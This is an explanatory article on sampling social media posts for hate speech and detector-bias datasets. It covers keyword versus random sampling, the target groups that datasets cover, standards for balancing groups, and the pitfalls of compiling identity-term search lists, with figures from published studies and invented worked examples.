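# Sampling posts by identity terms for hate speech and bias datasets

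## Why researchers search for hate speech by keyword

A hate speech dataset is a collection of posts, usually from social media, each labelled as hateful or not. Researchers usually build one by searching a platform for chosen words and labelling a selection of the posts returned. Many of the words are identity terms, such as "Jewish" or "lesbian", which name a social group but are not insults in themselves. The full set of words and patterns in a search is called a term list, and the posts that researchers select with it make up a keyword sample. The alternative is a random sample, which researchers draw by chance from all the posts on a platform in a given period, language or country.

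### What counts as hate speech, and what the datasets are for

Definitions of hate speech differ on borderline cases but share a core meaning. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review by Yin and Zubiaga (2021), describes it as speech that attacks a group (the target group) or one of its members, or stirs up hate against them, because of some real or perceived part of their identity. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, by Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), calls this group-directed abuse and separates it from abuse of a person as an individual. Under this distinction, calling everyone of a stranger's religion vermin is hate speech, while calling the stranger an idiot is offensive but not hate speech.

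Beyond that core, researchers define hate speech differently. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, told their labellers that no word, however offensive, makes a tweet hateful by itself, whereas Waseem and Hovy's 2016 guidelines treated a racial or sexist slur as enough. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, a competition for detection systems, counted only hate against women and immigrants. *Explain the Flag* (2026) lists political affiliation, occupation and addiction alongside race and religion. An attack on Republicans is therefore hate speech under some definitions and ordinary political abuse under others, and comparing the share of hateful posts in two datasets is of little use without also comparing their definitions.

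Researchers build these datasets mainly to train detectors, the models that label posts as hateful or not. A detector may be a small model trained for the task or a general language model with a prompt. Researchers use other datasets to test detectors, and some of these tests look for bias, meaning that a model does better or worse depending on which group a post names. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Llama Guard 3, a safety model that Meta built from one of its language models. The test used F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 89.6 on texts about religious groups and 78.3 on texts about sexuality. Scores for individual groups varied more, from 92.8 for Christians to 63.5 for straight people.

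According to Yin and Zubiaga, a neutral word such as "gay" or "woman" can be enough to make a detector flag a harmless post. To measure this error, researchers need a bias-testing dataset with many harmless posts that name the group, as well as hateful ones.

### What random sampling costs

Most posts are not hateful. Across the Twitter samples in *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an average of 0.7% of posts were hateful, with a low of 0.2% in Kenya and a high of 1.7% in India. At the average rate, researchers would have to label about 143,000 posts to find 1,000 hateful ones, compared with about 3,000 if 33% of posts were hateful.

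For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) paid about $5,000 to have three workers label each of 9,667 tweets, or roughly 52 cents a tweet. At that rate, labelling the random sample would cost about $74,000 and labelling the richer one about $1,600.

The 33% figure comes from a study of Nigerian Twitter, *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), which drew a keyword sample and a random sample from the same collection of 2.2 billion tweets. The keyword search used 89 words associated with hate and 45 words for communities that are often its targets, such as Fulani, Igbo, Christians and women. Of the 1,607 matching tweets the researchers labelled, about 530 were hateful, compared with 49 of the 30,000 in the random sample. The keyword sample gave more than ten times as many hateful tweets for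 about a nineteenth of the labelling. Because the search used both sorts of word, we can't tell from the 33% what share of tweets would have been hateful in a search for community names alone.

| Way of choosing posts | Hateful share | Posts to label for 1,000 hateful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random, Nigerian Twitter (Tonneau and colleagues, NaijaHate) | 0.16% | 625,000 |
| Random, Twitter average (Tonneau and colleagues, HateDay) | 0.7% | 143,000 |
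| List of hate terms (Davidson and colleagues) | 5% | 20,000 |
| Mixed search words and chosen accounts (Basile and colleagues) | about 10% | 10,000 |
| Community names and hate words (Tonneau and colleagues, NaijaHate) | 33% | 3,000 |

The definitions differ from row to row, so the comparison is rough, but the gaps are far too large for the definitions alone to explain.

Random sampling is even less practical for researchers interested in one particular group. If 0.7% of posts are hateful and one in twenty of those attacks that group, collecting 1,000 such posts at random would mean labelling nearly 2.9 million. No academic project has the budget for that, which is the main reason keyword search was the most common way of gathering posts in the datasets that Yin and Zubiaga compared. The same constraint explains why the datasets contain a much larger share of abuse than the platforms do.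 Vidgen and Derczynski found that on average 36.7% of the content in 63 datasets was abusive, and they put the true share on most platforms at probably under 1%.

### Four kinds of search word

A search for identity terms returns whatever people write about a group or as members of it, including news, prayers, jokes, complaints of discrimination, and some hate. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025) uses conversations from X, formerly Twitter, found by searching for words about Jews and Judaism. The stated aim was to raise the chance of finding hate against Jews. The sample has 92 conversations, all containing both hate and replies opposing it, yet only 123 of their 720 tweets were hateful, and 422 were neither hateful nor a reply to hate. Researchers who search this way have to read many posts that aren't hateful, but they may find hateful posts that contain no insulting word, which *Explain the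 Flag* treats as one of the two main forms of hate speech. They also collect the harmless mentions needed for a bias test.

Slurs are words whose ordinary use insults a group, though members may reclaim them. Searching for them is sometimes a surer way to find hate speech. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter with a list from Hatebase, a website that compiles words its users regard as hate speech. Most of their labellers judged only 5% of the tweets hateful and 76% merely offensive. The offensive tweets included rap lyrics and slurs used casually among friends. *Hate Lingo* (2018) also relied on Hatebase, but kept only explicit phrases and added further filters. In samples from its two main collections, annotators judged 95.6% and 97.8% of tweets hateful. A slur search can thus return almost entirely hateful posts if researchers keep only the most explicit hate. The platform matters too.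 For *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), researchers searched 4chan, Gab, Telegram and similar sites for well-known anti-Muslim slurs, and their annotators found further coded terms while labelling the results.

Searches for general insults and the phrases around them mostly find quarrels between individuals. In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) looked for offensive language of every sort by searching for phrases that often introduce an insult, such as "you are" and "she is". Of the tweets matching these two phrases, 21.0% and 26.6% respectively were offensive. The researchers also tried "they are", the phrase best suited to finding remarks about a group, but dropped it when only 5.9% of its trial matches were offensive. The finished dataset contained 14,100 tweets, of which 4,640 were offensive. Only 1,152 of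 the offensive tweets attacked a group.

Searching by hashtag or topic word collects posts from a particular argument and the people who were having it at the time. In the same dataset, 34.7% of tweets matching "gun control" were offensive, compared with none of the trial matches for "medical marijuana". Because political words matched so many offensive tweets, Zampieri and colleagues used them to collect half of their tweets, so American party politics makes up a much larger share of the dataset than of Twitter. Among the political words, "liberals" had the highest share of offensive tweets, at 38.0%. Whether it counts as a topic word or an identity term depends on whether the definition of identity includes politics.

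Researchers can also use topic words to find online communities instead of single posts. *Shifting Patterns of Extremist Discourse on Facebook* (2026) used an expert's list of hateful phrases and slogans from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to identify 128 Facebook groups that might be spreading hate. It then collected a year of posts from 32 of the groups, whether or not a post contained a listed phrase.

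In practice, keyword lists mix identity terms, insults and hashtags. The most frequent English search words in the tweets that Basile and colleagues collected included "migrant", "refugee", "women", two common insults for women, and the hashtag #buildthatwall.

### What a list catches and what it misses

Rahman and colleagues drew the trade-off as two overlapping circles, one for all hateful posts and one for all posts that match the term list. The circles make three regions:

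- **Hateful matches.** These lie in the overlap, and they are what the search is for.
- **Harmless matches.** The Hatebase list included "bird" and "charlie", so Davidson and colleagues paid people to label tweets that had no connection with hate. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a person who asks others to stop calling them black, on the ground that the word is just a colour.
- **Hateful posts that the list misses.** One of their examples is a tweet that mocks Republicans for getting nothing done while in full control of government. It contains no word from any hate list.

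A random sample is expensive, but it includes hateful posts with and without the keywords in their true proportions. A keyword sample leaves out every hateful post without a keyword, however many matches the researchers label.

A keyword list can be judged by its precision, the share of its matches that are what the searcher wanted, and its recall, the share of everything the searcher wanted that it finds. Precision is easy to check by reading a few hundred matches and counting the relevant ones. Recall is much harder to check because the relevant posts that the list missed are not in the keyword sample, so researchers have to look for them in a random sample or by some other method.

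In Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of Nigerian tweets, 46 of the 49 hateful tweets contained none of the 134 search words, so the list had a recall of about 6%. With only 49 hateful tweets in the sample, the true recall could easily be twice that, but the list would still miss most of the hate on Nigerian Twitter.

Builders of hate speech datasets have generally accepted low recall for the sake of precision. Davidson and colleagues explicitly recommended this, writing that if one must use a list, a small precise one is better than a large one that catches more. Rahman and colleagues point out that lawyers searching documents for a court case and doctors gathering studies for a medical review do the opposite, because missing a relevant document is the worse mistake for them. Low recall does little harm to a hate speech dataset meant to supply blatant examples, but a lot to one meant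 to measure how well a detector handles hate in general.

For identity terms, the first circle in Rahman and colleagues' diagram has to represent all posts about the intended group, hateful or not. The precision of an identity term is then the share of its matches that are about that group. A post about a black car lowers the precision of "Black", but a post by someone who objects to being called black doesn't, even though it would be a wasted match in the original diagram. Recall becomes the share of all relevant posts in the pool that the list finds. The share of matches that are hateful is a separate measure, called prevalence.

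### From hand-made lists to generated text

According to Yin and Zubiaga, researchers first framed hate speech detection as a task for software in the early 2010s. The dataset of Davidson and colleagues is a good example of that decade's work. They searched Twitter for terms listed in Hatebase, found tweets from 33,458 users, and downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all. They then drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term, and at least three crowd workers labelled each one.

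Other researchers soon mixed methods. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, planned a dataset of 80,000 tweets with 87.5% drawn at random. The rest were tweets that contained a word from either of two lists and that a sentiment program scored as strongly negative. Rahman and colleagues selected tweets without a word list. They trained five kinds of model on five older datasets, used the models to score a large random collection of tweets, and labelled a sample of those that any model rated likely to be hateful. About 14% of the sample was hateful. The older datasets had themselves relied heavily on keyword search, so word lists still had some indirect influence on the selection.

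In 2026, researchers still use word lists, usually as one stage among several. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) combines a word list with hand labelling and predictions from a language model. The list contains identity terms, slurs and coded words for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, and was used to collect about 150,000 Reddit posts. Other teams skip the search and have language models write the posts. Zhang and colleagues used eight models to produce 791,000 labelled texts about 34 identity groups, each written in the voice of an imagined speaker. More than half of their pool of speakers came from real 4chan posts that an existing detector had scored as likely attacks on an identity.

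Generating posts with a language model avoids the problem that hate speech is rare, and so removes the cost argument for keyword search. Researchers still have to choose the groups, and sometimes the words. *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026), for example, instructed its model to include a given keyword in every sentence. Vidgen and Derczynski had already cautioned that synthetic posts might not resemble the abuse people really write. The results also depend on the model used. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) rebuilt an earlier generated test set and found that none of the OpenAI models it added produced any hate speech, while Mistral produced the largest number of hateful texts.

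## Deciding which groups and settings to cover

Before writing a term list, researchers have to decide which groups, platform, language, country and period the dataset will cover. They make some of these decisions without noticing. For example, a team may copy a definition of hate speech that names six kinds of group and then search only for words about two of them.

### Defined, built-in and detected targets

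In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten years of datasets and distinguished three kinds of target. Conceptualized targets are the groups that researchers name when they define hate speech. Operationalized targets are the groups that researchers take practical steps to include or track, such as searching for their names or asking labellers to record whom each post attacks. Detected targets are the groups that appear in the posts, whether or not the researchers planned to include them.

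Suppose a team defines hate speech as attacks based on race, gender or religion but searches only for words about women. All three are defined targets, but only gender is a built-in target. If many of the posts attack feminists for being left-wing, politics is a detected target that the team didn't plan for. Yu and colleagues warn that a detector trained on such data might appear to detect hate against women while actually flagging opposition to the left.

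### Which groups researchers have covered

Yu and colleagues searched three databases for papers published up to March 2022. Of the 2,533 papers that matched, 341 introduced a total of 492 new datasets. Only 138 of these were about hate speech by that name. The rest covered related subjects such as cyberbullying, toxicity and offensive language.

Race was a target in 38% of the datasets, gender in 35%, religion in 32%, sexuality in 22% and political affiliation in 19%. Age, class and disability were rare. For 36% of the datasets, the papers named no target group. These figures include both defined and built-in targets, because the reviewers often couldn't tell the two apart from a paper's text. The share of datasets built using practical steps to cover a group must therefore be lower, by an unknown amount.

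A newer collection has similar gaps. In *SubData*, Zhang and Fröhling describe a software library that combines ten existing datasets under one set of group labels. Only three of the datasets contain posts labelled as being about an age group, and the library has no category for social class. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) links detectors' poor performance on hate against disabled people to the shortage of research on it.

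The usual targets also differ by language. Race was the most common in English, German, Portuguese and Italian datasets, gender in Spanish, French and mixed Hindi-English ones, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian ones. Local politics and culture may explain much of this, but the differences matter when datasets are merged to train a multilingual detector. A model that learns from Spanish posts about women and Arabic posts about religion may do badly on Arabic posts about women, and nobody could tell why from the total number of posts in each language.

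Yu and colleagues found an explicit account of how posts were collected for only 170 of the 492 datasets. Of those, 57 used random sampling for at least part of the data and 52 used a list of keywords or something similar. By contrast, *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) found that 73 of 135 datasets used keywords, and that random sampling was one of the less common methods. Its keyword count includes hashtag searches, and 47 datasets count under more than one method. Yu and colleagues may also have counted as random some datasets whose creators drew at random from keyword matches, as Davidson and colleagues did. Their near tie between the two methods is weak evidence that random sampling is common, because it leaves out two-thirds of the datasets.

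### Fifteen datasets compared with their definitions

Yu and colleagues separately recorded the defined and built-in targets of 15 widely cited English datasets. The defined and built-in targets matched exactly in only three datasets. Seven had defined targets but no built-in ones. In many of these, the instructions mentioned particular groups, but labellers only marked each post as hateful or not, so the data doesn't record who was attacked. Two datasets had more built-in targets than defined ones. In one of them, researchers studying hate against immigrants found a lot of discussion of politicians and added politicians as a label. The other three datasets covered abuse in general and had neither defined nor built-in targets.

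To find the detected targets, the reviewers then searched the posts that the original labellers had marked as hateful for identity terms and slurs from a dictionary sorted into 11 categories. Where a paper had declared its targets, each undeclared category accounted for 1% to 16% of the hateful posts. Targets that researchers had defined were often scarce or missing when they were not built into the dataset, and more common when they were.

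The last two findings are less certain than the comparison of definitions with labels because they depend on the dictionary. The reviewers checked 33 of its matches, three per category, and found the right target in 21. They report this as an average precision of 68%, but with so few posts checked, the true figure could be from about 47% to 78%. An undeclared category at the low end of the 1% to 16% range could consist entirely of false matches.

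They did not measure recall, but the word lists suggest that it was poor for some groups. The nationality list includes "illegal immigrants" but neither "migrant" nor "refugee", two of the most common search words used to collect Basile and colleagues' dataset on women and immigrants. The dictionary found a nationality in 11% of that dataset's hateful tweets, but it may have missed many that attacked immigrants. The disability list matches too many posts because it consists of insults that people use against anyone. It omits "disabled" and "deaf", and it made disability look as common a target as race, at 9% of hateful posts each.

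An outsider can check which groups a dataset covers by listing the groups in its definition of hate speech, listing those in its search words and labels, and then reading a hundred of its hateful posts, drawn at random, and noting whom each one attacks. If a group appears only in the definition, the dataset can't support a claim about it.

### Broad categories, single groups and intersections

A dataset that covers religion may have very few posts about most religions. By Zhang and Fröhling's count, HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, has 3,196 posts about Muslims and 2,542 about Jews, but only 208 about Christians, 63 about Hindus and 10 about Buddhists. Muslims and Jews account for 94% of its posts about named religious groups and atheists. Zhang and colleagues note that the ten least common groups across all its categories together account for 2.7% of the labels. The review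 by Yu and colleagues recorded only broad categories, so it can't show gaps like these.

The gaps matter because a detector trained on hate against one group often performs poorly on hate against another. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, pooled posts from four datasets, trained a separate detector on hate against each of ten groups, and tested every detector on all ten. F1 was often above 70 when the training and test groups matched and below 40 when they didn't. Uneven coverage also limited the experiment to ten groups, because no other group had the 900 hateful posts it required.

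Broad categories are still somewhat useful. Detectors behaved most alike when they were trained on groups from the same category, such as two religions. Detectors trained on posts about race also worked better on posts about religion than on posts about gender and sexuality, perhaps because people who attack Muslims or Jews often treat them as races. Posts about one religious group are therefore a better temporary substitute for posts about another than posts about women are, but a team still needs posts about Hindus to report a score for Hindus.

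*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) recommends choosing groups based on the dataset's purpose. A tool that supports law enforcement should follow the law of the country where it will be used. Belgian law, for example, protects people on the basis of their language, while Dutch law doesn't. Platform policies are another source, but their categories are too broad to use as they stand. *HateXScore* (2026) spells out the groups covered by platform and United Nations policies, and lists 31 religious labels, from Baptist to Zoroastrian, and 40 under disability, including asthma and celiac disease. Few teams could collect enough posts for all of these, so most have to choose, and they should publish the groups they left out.

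They should also publish how they merged labels. Zhang and Fröhling had to decide whether "Mexicans" in an older dataset belonged with Latinos under race or in a separate group under national origin, and they checked each dataset's documentation to see what its makers had meant. Later users can reverse such a decision only if they have the original labels.

Many hateful posts attack people for two identities at once, such as being Muslim and being a woman. In 24 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, labellers had to choose one label from a mutually exclusive list, so they could not record both identities. Other datasets collect this information and then lose part of it. For *Hostility Detection in UK Politics* (2024), a dataset of abuse aimed at members of parliament, labellers could mark several identities, but an expert then reduced such cases to the one that seemed dominant.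 The dataset kept combined labels only at a finer level, and only where labellers were confident. Yoder and colleagues used a simpler method, counting a post about Chinese women under both Asian people and women. Keeping both labels takes little extra work, and anyone who needs a single label can still derive one.

Collecting enough posts for each combination of groups is difficult. The 34 groups in Zhang and colleagues' generated dataset would make 561 pairs. Some of those pairs are meaningless, but most projects couldn't collect enough posts for even a tenth of them. A team that cares about intersections has to choose a few in advance and search for them specifically.

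### Whether to include majority groups

Khurana and colleagues describe three ways to treat dominant groups, meaning those that a society's institutions generally favour and that carry no stigma. A dataset can treat attacks on these groups like any other hate, leave those attacks out, or count only the worst, such as calls for violence. The argument for treating dominant groups differently is that hate does more damage to people with less power. One argument against is that some laws, including Dutch law, don't make this distinction.

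Some theorists also argue that hate against dominant groups is a different kind of speech, which might confuse a detector. Yoder and colleagues tested this by removing such hate from seven datasets, and detection clearly improved in two. But detection also improved in two when they removed hate against other groups that appeared about as often, so they found no good technical reason to exclude dominant groups. They also noticed that much of the hate labelled as anti-white used insults for poor white people or for white women with Black partners. A team that drops "white people" from its list would lose those posts as well.

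The case for including majority groups is stronger for a bias test. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Llama Guard 3 scored lowest for straight people and men, and a test limited to minorities would have missed both.

### Platform, language, country and period

In Yu and colleagues' review of hate speech datasets, 55% came from Twitter and 61% were in English. Datasets in other languages have multiplied since 2017, but Wang and colleagues found that English's share had stayed the same. English datasets also over-represent the United States and Britain.

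The setting affects which groups are worth including. In the random samples that Tonneau and colleagues drew for HateDay, politics accounted for up to 66% of hateful tweets in German and for none in Arabic. Religion accounted for 41% in India, mostly in attacks on Muslims, and for none in Kenya. Some targets, such as caste in India, appeared in only one place. A group list written for the United States would therefore miss some of the main targets elsewhere, even in other countries where people tweet in English.

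The hateful share of the German sample could fall from about 1% to about a third of a percent under a definition of hate speech that leaves out politics.

These samples are a limited guide to local targets because they all come from one platform on one day, September 21, 2022, and Kenya's contained only 31 hateful tweets. If one in twenty hateful tweets in Kenya were based on religion, a sample of 31 would include none of them about a fifth of the time. People who know the country can identify some of the targets that a small sample misses. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in 15 African languages, used native speakers as labellers because hate depends heavily on local context.

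The period matters because targets, vocabulary and platform rules all change. The age list in Yu and colleagues' dictionary includes "boomerremover", a nickname for COVID-19, which would find nothing in posts from 2016. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic speech, so posts from before and after such a change may differ partly because moderators removed different things. A dataset should give the exact dates of its posts, which may be years earlier than the paper.

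### Four standards of balance

After listing the groups, researchers have to decide how many posts each should get. They can give every group the same number, or base the number on the group's share of the population, the share of the platform's hateful posts that target it, or the severity of the harm. In an invented example, a team wants 1,000 hateful posts about four religious groups in one country. It has census figures, a random sample that shows each group's share of the hateful posts, and ratings of how severe the average hateful post about each group is, from 1 (mild insult) to 5 (call for killing). For the severity quota, the team multiplies each group's share of the hateful posts by its rating and scales the results to add up to 1,000.

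| Group | Share of population | Share of hate | Severity | Equal quota | Population quota | Observed-hate quota | Severity quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 70% | 10% | 1 | 250 | 700 | 100 | 40 |
| Muslims | 20% | 50% | 2 | 250 | 200 | 500 | 400 |
| Hindus | 8% | 20% | 2 | 250 | 80 | 200 | 160 |
| Jews | 2% | 20% | 5 | 250 | 20 | 200 | 400 |

The quota for posts about Jews ranges from 20 to 400. If a detector misses 40% of the hateful posts about them, a test with 20 posts would measure that rate to within about 21 percentage points, and a test with 400 would measure it to within about 5.

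**Equal numbers** are best for comparing groups, since every group's score is then about equally reliable. HateCheck, a widely used set of short test sentences, has either 357 or 373 hateful cases for each of seven groups, according to the counts in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025). The same reasoning applies to languages. For *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), researchers cut every language down to about 4,500 hateful posts and 4,500 others, so that English and German wouldn't look easier merely because they had more training data. But an average over equal-sized groups doesn't describe any real platform.

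**Share of population** suits questions about the general public, such as how often a detector wrongly flags a harmless post about a typical resident's religion. It works poorly for collecting hate speech. In the example, the team would fill 70% of its quota with posts about the group that receives 10% of the hate. It also fails when groups overlap, since women alone would take up half the quota in most countries. Census figures may not match the platform's users either.

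**Share of observed hate** is the right standard for estimating how much of a platform's hate a detector would catch. Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors did better where the targets researchers had studied matched those in the random sample. The shares have to come from a random sample, because shares from a keyword search partly reflect which words the researchers chose. *SoftHateBench* (2026), a test of how well detectors recognise hostility in polite language, has at least 20 items for each of its 28 groups and otherwise keeps what its makers call natural frequencies. But its items derive from older hate speech datasets, so those frequencies reflect what earlier researchers collected as well as what people post.

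**Severity of harm** makes sense as a criterion for a moderation team that most wants to avoid missing threats and calls for violence. It requires graded labels, which few datasets have. One exception is Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of social media comments. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) explains that its scores run from supportive to genocidal. These scores reflect how bad a comment seems to raters, who bring their own views of who can be harmed. Yoder and colleagues note that raters in that collection scored hate against dominant groups as less severe on average. A team that uses such ratings to set quotas adopts the raters' judgement about power, which may be fair.

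The choice of standard can change the same detector's overall score. Suppose a detector in the invented country catches 90% of the hate against Christians, 60% against Muslims, 80% against Hindus and 50% against Jews. Its overall score is then 82% with the population quota, 70% with equal numbers, 65% with the observed-hate quota and 60% with the severity quota. A team with enough resources should collect equal numbers, report each group separately, and calculate any overall figure afterwards by weighting the groups, so that anyone who prefers another standard can redo the calculation.

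Sometimes a group has too few good posts to meet a quota. *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), a set of expert-written conversations that answer hate and misinformation, covers groups unevenly because reliable fact-checks were far easier to find for some than for others. It leaves the numbers uneven instead of padding the smaller groups with weak examples. That is reasonable for training data, though it makes comparisons between groups less reliable.

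Harmless posts need their own quota because their number determines how precisely a team can measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that a detector flags as hateful. HateCheck's harmless cases are less evenly divided among groups than its hateful cases. It has 178 harmless cases about gay people but only 106 each about immigrants and trans people.

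## Writing and testing the list of identity terms

Once a team has chosen its groups, it needs words to search for posts about them. Most teams think up the words themselves. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (Wankmüller, 2022) lists 17 social science studies that selected texts by keyword. In 15 of them, the researchers apparently chose at least some of the words, and the lists ranged from 1 to 218 words.

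A team's own list reflects the names its members know. Yu and colleagues found that researchers at American institutions dominate the production of hate speech datasets. These researchers will think of "Latino" but may not know that Indian officials call Dalits, the people at the bottom of the Hindu caste system, "Scheduled Castes", or that people shorten this to "SC".

### Where the terms come from

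Published lexicons are the quickest outside source of terms, but those made for hate speech research are mostly lists of insults. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026), a dictionary of ordinary words that became insults, merged nine of them into 21,263 entries. Searching with such a list finds mostly posts that refer to a group by insults, and few of the harmless mentions that a bias test needs. The lexicons also don't distinguish between a word's meanings. After a first clean-up, the merged list had 6,696 words, of which at least 2,503 had both an insulting meaning and a neutral one.

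Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, found "India" listed as a slur in Hatebase, the site that Davidson and colleagues used for their search. Ali and colleagues reduced six lexicons to 749 words, partly by removing entries that are harmless in most contexts. This makes sense for a list of insults, but it removes the words that a search for identity terms needs.

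According to a notice on Hatebase's site, its owners retired the database in 2022, deleted its user data and deprecated the interface that let other software fetch its terms. People can still browse the site as an archive. The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase*, an outdated page by a group that works to prevent genocide, still describes the database as in active development.

The archive covers more than 95 languages and 175 countries, according to Hatebase's *The Platform*, but researchers can't rely on it for words that appeared after 2022. Researchers also have copies of different sizes. Ali and colleagues counted 1,565 entries and Franzese and colleagues counted 2,589, so naming Hatebase in a paper is not enough to identify the list.

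Census categories supply neutral names, along with population figures that a team may need for its quotas. But officials write these names for forms, and few people type "American Indian or Alaska Native" in a post. The US census also doesn't ask about religion. The same label can refer to different people in different countries. In Britain "Asian" usually means people with roots in South Asia, while many Americans think first of East Asia.

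Specialist vocabularies contain many more identity terms than a census. In *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022) used one with 14,280 entries on gender, sex and sexual orientation, including more than 200 slang terms and more than 200 nonbinary and culturally specific identities. They applied it to 18,948 online comments that human labellers had not marked as being about gender or sexual orientation, and reported that 575 of them, or 3%, did mention such groups.

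Some of these are real oversights, but at least one, on abortion and birth control, is about a topic more than a group. A cruder version of the search also matched "serve" in a comment calling the Congressional Black Caucus unfit to serve. A vocabulary this large needs as much checking and removal of bad terms as a lexicon of insults.

Members of a group know its current names, abbreviations and spellings, including ones that aren't in any reference work. Their knowledge is most useful where software offers little help. Twitter's interface for researchers supported only two of the 15 languages in *AfriHate*, Amharic and Tigrinya. Native speakers therefore suggested keywords and corrected lists taken from Hatebase and PeaceTech Lab, and for Kinyarwanda and Twi they gathered all the tweets by hand.

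The wording of the request affects which terms people suggest. AfriHate asked for hateful, abusive or controversial words, which will mostly elicit insults. A team that wants identity terms should ask what people call the group in ordinary conversation. It should also ask several people who differ in age, region and politics, since each knows the names used in their own circle.

Local experts can correct spellings and catch words that mean something else in a neighbouring language. Aliyu, Wajiga and Murtala (2024) crowdsourced keywords in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo for *A Multilingual Dataset for Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection*, and three linguists, all lecturers, checked them. But lecturers may prefer standard forms to the ones that teenagers type, and a correct term can still match irrelevant posts. For example, the Hausa hate keywords include "Boko Haram", the name of a jihadist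 group, which also matches ordinary news about its attacks.

### How matching distorts the counts

Search errors can change one group's count more than another's, and the simplest ones involve word endings. A search that accepts only whole words misses "Muslims" when the term is "Muslim", but it loses nothing for "Chinese" because the plural is the same. A search that also accepts longer words containing the term matches "Caucasian" for "Asian" and "transport" for "trans", but picks up almost nothing extra for "lesbian".

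Searching for only one form of a term misses more posts in languages with more word endings. A Polish search for "Ukrainiec", a Ukrainian man, misses forms such as "Ukraińca", "Ukraińcy" and "Ukrainka". This is easy to overlook because dictionaries list only the base form. Franzese and colleagues deliberately removed plurals from theirs. The safest method is to list every form for every group.

Spelling varies most for names that come from another language or alphabet, such as "Uyghur", also spelled "Uighur" and "Uygur", or "Yorùbá", which people type with or without its accents. People also write "trans woman" as one word or two. Some variation is deliberate. Ali and colleagues describe people who misspell slurs or insert punctuation to get past filters, and the same tricks work on identity terms. People who disguise a group's name often do so to attack the group, so a list without altered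 spellings probably misses more hateful posts than harmless ones.

Many identity terms have other senses. "Black" is a colour, "Polish" is also something for shoes and nails, and "Indian" can refer to India or to Native Americans. "Straight" appears mostly in directions and phrases such as "straight away", while "lesbian" has practically one meaning, so raw counts would greatly overstate how often people discuss straight people compared with lesbians. Capital letters help separate "Polish" from "polish", but not at the start of a sentence or in posts typed in lower case.

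*Exploring the effect of streamed social media data variations* (2021) adds that short search terms sometimes mean something else in another language. "Roma", for example, is also the Italian name for Rome and the name of a football club. Without a language filter, a search for posts about Roma people can return many football match reports.

Outsiders often call a group by a different name than its members do, and the choice of name can reveal the writer's attitude. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* includes "Mohammedan" among the semi-coded terms it studied in anti-Muslim posts. Searching only for "Muslim" misses those posts, while relying on "Mohammedan" makes discussion of Muslims look far more hostile than it is. Members may also disagree about a name, as with "Gypsy", which many Roma reject but many English Gypsies use.

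*Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization* (2024) found the same effect in political language when it compared keyword samples with a full set of tweets. A broad list of political terms gave nearly the same spread of opinion as the full set, but a list of terms used mainly by the left or mainly by the right shifted it strongly. If hostile and friendly writers use different names for a group, the list of identity terms should include both.

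People usually refer to some groups with a phrase rather than a single word. A post about disabled people may say "people with disabilities", "my brother uses a wheelchair" or "kids on the spectrum", and a search for "disabled" would miss all three. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a comment that called gender dysphoria a mental disorder. None of its ten labellers marked it as being about LGBT people, so human readers can also miss a group that a post describes without naming.

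The combined effect can be enormous. In the invented example below, a platform has exactly 12,000 posts about each of three groups.

| Group | Matches | Precision | Relevant posts found | Recall | All relevant posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 40,000 | 24% | 9,600 | 80% | 12,000 |
| Muslims | 10,000 | 96% | 9,600 | 80% | 12,000 |
| Disabled people | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 15% | 12,000 |

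The search returns 20 times as many matches for Black people as for disabled people, although the platform's users discuss the two groups equally often. Raw match counts show how often the search terms appear rather than how often users discuss each group.

### How badly people recall keywords

Even people who know a subject well forget most of the words for it. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates at a highly selective college. The researchers told participants about 10,000 tweets that contained the word "healthcare", posted around the time of the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare, and asked for keywords that would select the tweets about Obamacare and leave out the rest. Participants could look at a sample of the tweets but not at other sources. They then repeated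 the task for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

No two participants wrote the same list. The median participant named eight words for Obamacare and seven for the bombing. The participants named 149 different words for Obamacare, and 66% of those words appeared on only one list each, as did 59% of the words for the bombing.

These percentages somewhat overstate the disagreement, because a word that many people named counts only once. If the average Obamacare list had about eight words, the 43 lists held about 340 entries, of which about 98, or 29%, were words that nobody else named. Most of the words a person listed were therefore also on somebody else's list, but each person still left out nearly all of the 149 words.

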